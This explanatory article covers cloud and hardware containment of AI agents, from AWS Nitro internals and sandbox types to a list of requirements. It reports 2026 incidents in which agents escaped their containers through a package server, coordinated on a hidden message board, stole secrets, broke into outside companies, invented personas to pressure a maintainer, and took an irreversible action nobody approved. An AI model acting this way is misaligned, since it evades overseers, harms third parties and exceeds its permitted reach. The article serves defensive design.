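# Hardware-level containment of AI agents and the duties of cloud providers

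## What a cloud provider controls when an AI agent runs

Hardware-level containment of AI agents means using a physical component to limit what an agent can reach or do, where software on the agent's own processor cannot change that component. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or calling online services. Many agents run on machines rented from cloud providers. The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting*, following the US standards institute NIST, describes these companies' business as metered, on-demand access to computing resources.

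Containing AI agents became a political issue in 2026, after agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. By September, members of Congress from both parties had introduced "kill switch" bills that would require AI developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their products, USA Today reported. A developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work, usually as a customer of the cloud provider. The provider did not write the agent and often cannot read what it is doing, but it owns the processor, the network card and the power supply.

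### One task from prompt to result

A language model only takes in text and produces more text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model, a process called inference. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tasks, keeps its memory and carries out every action the agent takes.

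*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a message about which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current folder, and finally the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model's address, which the user can change in a configuration file. The model replies with a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message to the user instead of another request.

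Each request Codex sends to the model contains the conversation so far, including the contents of files the agent has read, because Codex does not rely on the model's host to store earlier exchanges. Once the conversation grows too long, Codex sends a shortened version. The company that hosts the model therefore receives a running account of the work, even if the work happens on someone else's machine.

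The agent may also need an outside service. Codex can use tools that the user plugs in through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. Its sandbox, the restricted space in which commands run, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Bolin writes that plugged-in tools have to enforce their own guardrails. If a tool has none, any limit has to come from the machine and the network underneath.

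### Down the stack

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published unusually detailed information about its servers, so this section uses them as its example. Other providers' machines may differ in the details. AWS calls its design the Nitro System and has used it in every server type launched since the start of 2018 (AWS, 2024).

The top layer is the application, which consists of the harness and any code the customer has added. The deployer can log every prompt and command there and can stop the agent by ending its process. The next layers down are the runtime (the language interpreter and the container that packages the code) and the operating system, which controls what each program may open. On an ordinary rented machine, the customer runs these too. Anyone with administrator rights at this level can watch and end any process. An agent that obtained those rights could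 do the same, and could also switch off monitoring software running alongside it.

The provider's control starts at the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines. Through the hypervisor, the provider can stop a virtual machine without any cooperation from the operating system inside. AWS lists only three main jobs for its own hypervisor: carrying out commands to start and stop virtual machines, dividing up memory and processors, and assigning devices. It has no command line for an administrator to log in to.

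AWS can switch off a customer's machine, but it says that no mechanism exists for any person or system to log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory. This is a company's claim about its own product. In support, a slide presentation by AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group and points out that AWS's service terms make the restriction legally binding.

The network card on these servers is itself a computer, called a data processing unit (DPU). AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that all access to the outside network goes through separate cards, whether the main processor runs Amazon's hypervisor or the customer has the whole machine. An agent that has taken over its operating system, or even the hypervisor, still has to send its traffic through a device it does not control. The card has access to the traffic's destination and volume, but it cannot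 read content that the agent has encrypted for the recipient.

Accelerator chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic of inference. Only the machine that runs the model needs them, and the agent often works on a different machine, so a limit built into the chip may not be where the commands it is supposed to restrain are run. On virtual machines, the hypervisor assigns the chips. Here too, AWS says that its employees have no way to access the data that customers send to an accelerator (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024).

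The lowest level of control is power. A security chip on the main board controls the processors' reset pins and can hold the processors in reset, which keeps them from starting. On a server without a hypervisor, Amazon's controller card uses this chip and a private link to a small management processor to start, stop and reset the machine, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. The cards usually share the server's power supply, so cutting power to a server also turns off the card that monitors it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that cutting power to a whole building "could be trivially easy". Doing so also stops every other customer's work in the building.

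### Hardware-level and infrastructure-level control

The reset pins and the network card make hardware-level control possible, in which a physical component enforces a limit that software on the agent's own processor cannot change. In infrastructure-level control, the provider's own systems (hypervisor, network, identity service) enforce the limit from outside the customer's workload. A single restriction can combine both. For example, the provider's network software may hold a rule about permitted destinations while a separate card applies it to the traffic.

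The words "on the agent's own processor" matter in that definition because the controls can still be changed from elsewhere. AWS can replace the software on its cards while a server is running, provided the update has a valid cryptographic signature, and customers can change many network rules with an ordinary request to AWS's management systems. An agent might be able to make the same request. *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS's guidance for its service for running agents, warns that any code inside an agent's sandbox can obtain the credentials of the role under which the sandbox operates. If a customer has carelessly given that role permission to edit network rules, the agent can use those credentials to allow itself outside access without attacking the hardware, and the card will enforce the new rule.

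### What the customer rents

The product determines how much of the stack the provider manages. Customers who rent a bare server get the whole machine, and AWS lets them run their own hypervisor or none. With a virtual machine, the customer brings an operating system and the provider runs the hypervisor beneath it.

A managed agent sandbox goes further, because the customer hands over the agent's code and the provider runs it. AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes Amazon's version, in which each session gets its own microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts in a fraction of a second. A session can last up to eight hours, after which the service destroys the microVM and clears its memory, though files can survive if the customer has asked for persistent storage. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents also give each session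 its own virtual machine and restore its files when the session resumes. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes a hybrid in which AWS manages servers that sit in the customer's own account, and security work is divided differently.

A customer using a hosted model pays for answers to prompts instead of renting a machine. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for this, AWS copies the software of the model's developer into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer does not see the prompts or the replies.

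Cloud contracts divide security work along the same lines, under the name "shared responsibility". In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. For example, a customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system and configure the firewall that AWS supplies.

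A managed sandbox moves only some of this work to the provider. AWS isolates the microVM, updates the core of the operating system and secures the underlying network. The customer remains responsible for the agent's code, its permissions, the commands it runs, defence against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and the rules on what the sandbox may contact. Under AWS's guidance, the customer is responsible for everything inside the microVM. Little inside it restricts the agent. For example, where a sandbox uses persistent storage, the system records file permissions but does not enforce them, because the agent is the only user.

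AWS could therefore meet all its own obligations for a sandbox whose outbound rules let the agent contact the entire internet. The provider has promised that the agent will not break into another customer's machine, but the customer is responsible for what the agent does through permitted connections. Any duty on cloud providers to contain agents would have to change this division of responsibility or add to it.

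### Three arrangements

How much a cloud provider controls depends a good deal on where the agent and its model run, which need not be the same place. In the one-cloud arrangement, the agent's working environment and its model run at the same provider, as when an AgentCore sandbox calls a model on Bedrock. In the two-cloud arrangement, the agent runs at one provider and calls a model hosted at another. AgentCore allows this, since it works with models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI as well as those on Bedrock. In the self-run arrangement, the customer runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, on rented bare servers and controls all the software.

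| Arrangement | What the provider of the agent's machine sees | What it can stop | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cloud | Destinations and volume of traffic; its systems also process the prompts and replies | The machine, its network access and its calls to the model | The deployer |
| Two-cloud | Destinations and volume of traffic, including encrypted calls to the model's host | The machine and its network access | The deployer; the model's host, which processes the prompts and can refuse to answer |
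| Self-run | Destinations and volume of traffic | The server and its network access | The deployer alone |

The one-cloud row needs some qualification, because a provider can process a prompt without keeping it or showing it to anyone. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that may check prompts and replies for harmful content. If they find a likely violation, AWS may email the account holder for an explanation and may suspend access if the customer does not answer or will not comply. This procedure is reasonable for handling customers who break the rules, but it is slow when an agent is already doing damage.

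How much AWS retains depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps prompts and replies from Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic, the developer, makes human review a condition of access. AWS keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. These terms can change quickly. In June 2026, analysts at Securosis accused AWS of breaking its promise that developers would never see customers' data. The later retention policy states that AWS does the reviewing itself and does not share the content with developers.

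Whether an arrangement counts as one cloud or two depends on who operates the model, which is not always clear from the bill or the location of the hardware. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that customers buy through AWS and log in to with AWS credentials. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, the model also runs on Amazon's infrastructure. But Anthropic operates the model and processes the prompts, while AWS handles identity and billing. For containment, this is therefore a two-cloud arrangement, even when the model runs on Amazon's infrastructure. AWS could presumably refuse a login, but it would have no prompts to examine when deciding whether to do so.

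The self-run arrangement leaves the fewest parties able to intervene. No developer or model host can refuse the next request, and the prompts may never leave the customer's own servers. The provider can still reset the machine and block its traffic, but it would have to base that decision on traffic patterns or a complaint from outside.

### Behaviour, reach and stopping

Public debate tends to conflate three different aims. USA Today calls "kill switch" a catch-all phrase, and its examples include cutting power to a model's servers, isolating an agent from certain systems, and learning to interpret a model well enough to prevent a bad action.

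Interpreting a model, training it and giving it written instructions are all efforts to make it behave well. So is the message in which Codex describes the sandbox and tells the model where it may write. If a model ignored the message, the sandbox itself would restrict it only when it used the command-line tool.

Containment limits what an agent can reach, whatever it intends. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers applied this to a service for hosting agents. In their early design, code written by the model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials for outside services, so an attacker could get the credentials by persuading Claude to read its own environment. Narrower credentials would have helped, but the engineers thought this relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with them, and Claude was getting smarter. They instead moved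 the credentials out of the sandbox where the code runs. For plugged-in tools, a separate program now fetches the credential from a vault and calls the outside service on Claude's behalf. An agent can still misuse a service it has permission to call, but it cannot steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

Whether a provider can stop an agent depends on which part it shuts down. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping the agent. That seems right for a harness with copies on many machines and accounts at several model hosts. It is too pessimistic for an agent whose only copy is in one microVM with no route to anywhere it could copy itself. The provider can stop that agent by shutting down the microVM,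 because someone limited the agent's reach beforehand.

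## What the 2026 incidents show containment must do

In most of the incidents made public in 2026, someone believed that such a limit was already in place. The limits failed in four ways: a misconfiguration left an internet connection open, the harm went through a permitted connection, a credential gave agents more access than their task needed, or an agent took control of the machine it ran on. Nearly all the well-documented cases happened during tests inside laboratories, so they apply only partly to agents that customers deploy.

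### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the usual misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

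OpenAI operated the boundary that should have prevented this. Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, the containers could reach an internal package server. That server ran another company's software and could fetch files from the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and used them to make the server pass their requests to the internet.

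On 9 July an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as containment should even when an agent has taken over the machine. The agent then went through the package server. A separate network card applying the same rules would also have blocked the direct connection, but the agent could still have reached the package server because the rules allowed it.

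Over-broad credentials made the problem worse. Many agents shared one credential for the package server, which let them use the server as a message board without exploiting any flaw. In late June, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights with this credential. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on the message board. They investigated for METR, which evaluates AI models, and spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Each had its own sandbox, but they could all write to the package server.

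On 19 July, agents took control of an underlying server and then gained administrator rights over the server's cluster, which OpenAI ran in a public cloud. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's environment.

The cloud company could hardly have recognised the early traffic as hostile, because a package server constantly fetches files from the internet and only OpenAI knew which sites it was meant to contact. The later steps included requests to read stored secrets or open an entry point, which go to the cloud's own management systems. The cloud company could presumably have refused those requests if OpenAI had set a rule in advance. OpenAI has since added controls that block the creation of such entry points.

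A second infrastructure company, Modal, had a smaller part in the incident. One of its customers had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes, and an OpenAI agent used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief said that neither the company's platform nor its isolation had been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). That appears to be correct, and it matches the division of responsibility in cloud contracts. But isolating Modal's customers from one another did not prevent an agent from using a Modal sandbox to attack another company.

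### Alarms before and after the break-in

OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server the next day. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

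Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes, more mildly, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that its incident response leaders did not know in early July how significant the communication between agents was. The monitoring had produced alerts, but OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to stop the tests when one came in.

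The alert that finally led to the shutdown arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents took control of the underlying server about four hours later. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it already knew what to look for when it said this, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident.

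Stopping the agents took much longer than stopping a single program would have. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work with the responsible model family was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Leftover keys were also a problem. On 19 July, agents based on a different model had found some that earlier agents left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

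Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it. It caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to the police and published a notice on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection only on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Cloud providers know which customer is using which network address. If Hugging Face could have had such records checked quickly, it might have learned sooner whom to call, although the search is harder when an agent relays its traffic through other services.

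### Connections left open at a testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. All six involved a test environment at Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for AI developers. The instructions given to the model, Claude, described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company knew.

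Claude therefore did not have to break through anything. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted that company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences between three uncontrolled cases, and a working boundary would have kept all three models away from real systems however they behaved.

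An infrastructure operator could have done more here than in any other case. A default rule against outbound connections would have stopped all six runs, and a network card can apply such a rule without reading any content. Even without the rule, a scan of 9,000 targets should stand out in a record of destinations. But the operator would have needed to know that this customer wanted no outbound connections, since most customers do want them. The victims did not raise the alarm either. The earliest incidents date from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything by late July.

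Other developers had incidents in Irregular's environment too. In a statement on tests by outside firms, OpenAI writes that one of its models reached the internet there because of a misconfiguration and exploited a basic flaw in an outside website. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment, so a weakness at one supplier can expose several developers. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news item, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. The account is too brief to assign a cause.

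### Harm over permitted connections

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which its sandbox held. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

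In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent of each other.

In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Some agents had instructions that wrongly implied the task had no permitted solution, but others behaved this way with correct instructions.

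AISI operated the virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. No agent tried to break out of them. AISI had set almost no limit on the agents' internet use beyond the model's own judgement. It later concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test the boundaries.

The institute's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. A cloud provider could probably have noticed the Tor connection too. It would have had much more trouble noticing the rest, because programmers and agents use GitHub constantly and encryption hides whether a visitor is downloading a tool or posting under a false name. Blocking GitHub would have removed a legitimate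 source of tools. A rule that allowed downloading and blocked posting would fit the task better, but whatever enforces it must be able to tell them apart.

An OpenAI agent had already done something similar in June on an Australian government website. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that, during an internal test, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government called the impact minor.

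Two boundaries failed. The first was the portal's access control, which a government agency operated on an ageing system. The second was whatever OpenAI relied on to keep an agent with permission to browse from doing anything more. The government's investigation will also examine why its systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's contacts with three other public websites as entirely normal. If the provider of the agent's machine had looked only at the destination and volume of its traffic, it would have struggled to tell those visits from the break-in.

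News of the breach was slow to reach the government. According to documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the intrusion happened on 19 June and OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

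Companies also disagree about what needs reporting. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used an outside site as a message board and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI treated the agents' behaviour as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, rather than as a security incident. It pointed out that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

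### From laboratory tests to customers' agents

The laboratories had removed protections that customers normally get. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the harness and instructions from its public products. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments, which the company calls preliminary. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. If these developers' claims about their own products are right, the same model is much less likely to behave this way for an ordinary customer.

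The tests were also unusually hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents had far more computation for reasoning than OpenAI sells to customers.

But agents also got into trouble on ordinary tasks. In May, an OpenAI agent tried to get around its network limits because a spreadsheet exercise contained links it could not open. The first message on the board was a request for a missing data file. The Medicare agent was answering a research question. Customers often set tasks with broken links and missing files, usually without meaning to.

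One incident did involve a user's own agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, described it in August (ASD, 2026). The agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Deleting one entry involves so little traffic that a cloud provider would not have noticed. The harness or the service that held the list had to impose the limit, for example by asking the user to confirm.

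No one knows how often deployed agents cause such harm. Anthropic found 6 runs that broke into outside systems among 141,006 runs from a large and varied set of tests. AISI found 10 problem runs among 122, but it counted any action outside the permitted scope, in one difficult exercise with open internet access. The two rates aren't comparable, and a cloud provider can't use either to estimate what share of its customers' agents will need stopping.

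The laboratory results apply best to the self-run arrangement, where no model host applies filters and the customer can leave out monitoring, as the laboratories did. If the agent calls a model hosted by a developer or cloud company, the host's filters add protection that the laboratory agents lacked. Misconfigured networks and shared credentials are a risk in every arrangement because they do not depend on the model.

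### Requirements for containment

A cloud provider can meet some of the following requirements alone, but it needs help from the deployer or the developer to meet others. Restricting an agent's actions depends mostly on the deployer and the developer.

1. Outbound connections are off by default. Someone has to justify each destination before opening it, including broad access to the internet. This would have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's environment.

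2. Someone tests the boundary from inside the agent's environment before work begins and after every change. Telling a model that it has no internet access is no substitute for trying to connect.

3. The limits cover every service the agent can reach. A package server, cache or other shared service that has its own internet connection needs restrictions at least as strict as the agent's.

4. Limits on network access hold after an agent has taken over its operating system or the server underneath, so something outside that server has to enforce them.

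5. No credential within the agent's reach can change network rules, create new entry points, read unrelated secrets or alter the monitoring.

6. Each agent has its own credentials, which cover only its task and expire soon after it.

7. Agents cannot exchange messages or files through shared systems unless the deployer has chosen to allow it.

8. Where a permitted service lets an agent publish, delete, buy or contact people, the controls restrict those actions separately from access to the service. Actions that nobody can reverse need a person's approval.

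9. Monitoring runs while the agent works, in a place the agent cannot reach, and compares its activity with what the task should require. For this, the deployer has to tell the operator what normal activity looks like.

10. Each serious alert goes to a person with authority to stop the agent. If nobody can rule out danger within a fixed time, the agent stops automatically. OpenAI's 30 minutes is one possible limit. On 19 July, its agents took control of a server only about four hours after that day's alert.

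11. Stopping covers every copy of the agent, the workloads it has created, its credentials, and any keys or accounts it has left behind. It also preserves the evidence.

12. Records survive an attack on the agent's machine and link outgoing traffic to a particular agent and customer. METR wants investigators to be able to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Network records can supply only part of that, so the harness and the model's host have to keep records too.

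13. Outsiders can reach someone who is able to trace and stop an agent at any hour. Affected organisations hear about an incident directly and quickly, whether the company responsible calls it a security incident or misalignment.

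## Separating the agent from the machine it runs on

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers and took control of machines the containers ran on. How much an agent can reach after such an escape depends on what it shares with other programs on the machine. Programs in containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hypervisor and the hardware, so an agent inside one has to break through another layer to reach programs outside it.

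### How a processor keeps a virtual machine apart

A modern processor runs every instruction at some privilege level. Ordinary programs run at the lowest level and the kernel at a higher one. Instructions that change the layout of memory or control a device work only at the kernel's level. If a program tries to run one, the processor interrupts it and hands control to the kernel, which can refuse the request or end the program.

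Hardware virtualisation adds a privilege level above the kernel's, where the hypervisor runs. The kernel inside a virtual machine still has full control over the programs in that machine. When the kernel attempts an operation the hypervisor has reserved, the processor saves the virtual machine's state and switches to the hypervisor, which carries out, alters or refuses the request. The hypervisor can also set a timer that returns control to it at intervals, so software in a virtual machine cannot hold the processor indefinitely. An agent that gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine is still a level below the hypervisor.

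The kernel keeps page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical addresses, one block of memory (a page) at a time. In a virtual machine, the processor translates the result a second time, using tables that the hypervisor controls. If two virtual machines on one server both use a page numbered 100, the hypervisor's tables might send the first machine's page to physical page 7,000 and the second machine's to physical page 52,000. An agent that controls the first machine's kernel can rewrite that kernel's tables, but every address it produces still goes through the hypervisor's tables for that machine, which have no entry leading to physical page 52,000. When an address has no entry, the processor blocks the access and hands control to the hypervisor.

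Devices need a separate barrier because network cards, disks and accelerators can read and write memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables. An agent with direct control of such a device could tell it to copy another customer's memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this. It sits between devices and memory and translates each device's addresses using tables that the hypervisor fills in, so a device assigned to one virtual machine can reach only that machine's memory.

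This isolation is an infrastructure-level control assisted by hardware, though vendors often call it hardware isolation. The processor enforces rules set by the hypervisor, which runs on the same processor as the agent. An agent that exploited a flaw to take over the hypervisor could rewrite the second set of tables and read the memory of other virtual machines on the host.

Information can also leak when the tables are correct. Two programs that share a processor core also share its caches, which hold recently used data, so one can learn something about the other by timing its own memory accesses. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that different customers' virtual machines never share the caches closest to the core or run threads on the same core complex. Customers who divide up their own servers have to decide for themselves whether to separate workloads this way.

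### From containers to dedicated servers

A container is a group of ordinary processes, and the kernel shows them only their own files, processes and network connections. To open a file or send data, a program in the container makes a system call, which is a request to the host's kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them can let a program escape its container and get into all the others on that host. The Linux feature seccomp reduces this risk by blocking calls that a program does not need.

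gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a narrow set of calls to the host. To escape, an agent usually needs a flaw in gVisor and another in what lies beneath. In return, programs that make many system calls run more slowly. AWS Labs, which publishes ready-made designs for AWS customers, uses gVisor to run commands written by models on Kubernetes, a system for spreading containers over many machines. Its design also includes network rules for each tenant and a list of approved destinations.

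A microVM uses the processor's virtualisation features but leaves out most of a normal virtual machine's imitation hardware. Firecracker, AWS's open-source program for running microVMs, imitates only six devices, according to Northflank, a company that sells sandboxes. They include a network card, a disk and a very basic keyboard controller. Code inside the microVM can send malformed input to any of these devices, so fewer devices mean fewer places for a flaw. Another open-source project, Kata Containers, wraps an ordinary container in a small virtual machine, so developers can keep using their container tools.

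A microVM's host still has to be secure. In October 2026, a researcher used a flaw in the host's Linux kernel to break out of a Firecracker microVM, as iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported. The test host lacked some protections recommended for production. AWS said the flaw did not affect its services. Companies that run their own hosts, however, have to patch and restart them, because no change inside the microVM can fix the problem.

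A full virtual machine has a complete operating system and a wider range of devices, including accelerators. A dedicated server provides the most separation, since no other customer's software runs on it, but the customer pays for the whole machine and waits longest for it.

| Boundary | What the agent shares with others | Start-up time | Memory cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and hardware | Usually under a second | Little beyond the program itself | Code that the deployer has reviewed |
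| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Hardware, and a small part of the host's kernel | Close to a container | Somewhat more than a container | Short tasks with few credentials |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware, plus the host's kernel in some designs | A fraction of a second | A small kernel for each agent | Code written by a model |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | Seconds to minutes | A whole operating system for each agent | Desktop software and tasks that need an accelerator |
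| Dedicated server | The provider's network and management systems | Minutes or longer | The whole machine | Testing of dangerous abilities; self-run models |

Start-up time affects security as well as convenience. If a new machine takes minutes to start, deployers are tempted to reuse the old one, and the next task inherits any files, credentials or altered programs that the previous task left behind. A microVM starts quickly enough for every task to get a new one.

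### Amazon's separate cards and its new sandboxes

On a conventional host, the software that imitates network cards and disks runs on the same processors as the customers' virtual machines. AWS runs it on separate Nitro cards. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, considers the code much better protected from customers' workloads there (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*). An agent that attacks the networking code is attacking a different computer from the one that holds the memory of neighbouring virtual machines.

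According to AWS, the security chip that controls the processors' reset pins also protects the server's firmware, the software built into its components, from unauthorised changes. This matters most on bare-metal servers, where an agent that took over the machine might otherwise leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes AWS's use of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, on the hypervisor. Formal verification can show that one virtual machine cannot read another's memory, if the specification includes that requirement, but it can't show that a customer has set sensible network rules.

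Until late 2026, this boundary was hard to apply to individual agents on a customer's rented machines. Northflank explains that a rented virtual machine usually cannot create other virtual machines with hardware support, because the provider's hypervisor does not pass on the features this requires. In a guide to running Kata Containers, AWS had customers rent bare-metal servers.

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). The customer's rented machine, called the parent, gives up some of its processors and memory, and the Nitro hypervisor uses them to run a microVM. The microVM runs beside the parent instead of inside it, so an agent that takes over its own kernel is still outside the parent's operating system. But the parent launches and manages the sandboxes, so an attacker who controlled the parent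 could presumably launch and manage them too.

The feature costs nothing beyond the underlying machines, and on AWS's Kubernetes service a customer turns it on with one line of configuration. Because it is optional for each workload, an agent with permission to create workloads could omit that line and get an ordinary container. The customer therefore needs a rule that the agent cannot change and that rejects any agent workload without a sandbox.

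AWS offers an isolated mode, which protects the parent and neighbouring workloads from whatever runs in the sandbox, and a confidential mode, which also hides the sandbox's memory from the customer's own administrators. The confidential mode can also withhold decryption keys until the sandbox passes attestation, a signed check of the software it is running. The isolated mode is usually better for containing an agent, because in confidential mode administrators investigating a misbehaving agent could not read its memory.

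According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), the sandboxes have no direct access to GPUs, each virtual processor supports at most five of them, and machines whose cores run two threads at once provide only half their computing power. This last limit is probably there because two sandboxes aren't allowed to share a core.

The sandbox also does not restrict open network connections like the one in Irregular's test environment. Cross points out that the customer's network rules still have to do that.

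An older AWS product takes the opposite approach to networking. *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes virtual machines with no external network, no persistent storage and no way to log in. Their only link is a local connection to the parent instance. AWS designed them to protect sensitive data from a compromised parent, but they would also contain an agent unusually well, because everything the agent sent would have to pass through software on the parent. To use websites or install packages, the agent would need a relay on the parent, and that relay could become the weak point, as OpenAI's package server did.

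### Sandboxes from other cloud providers

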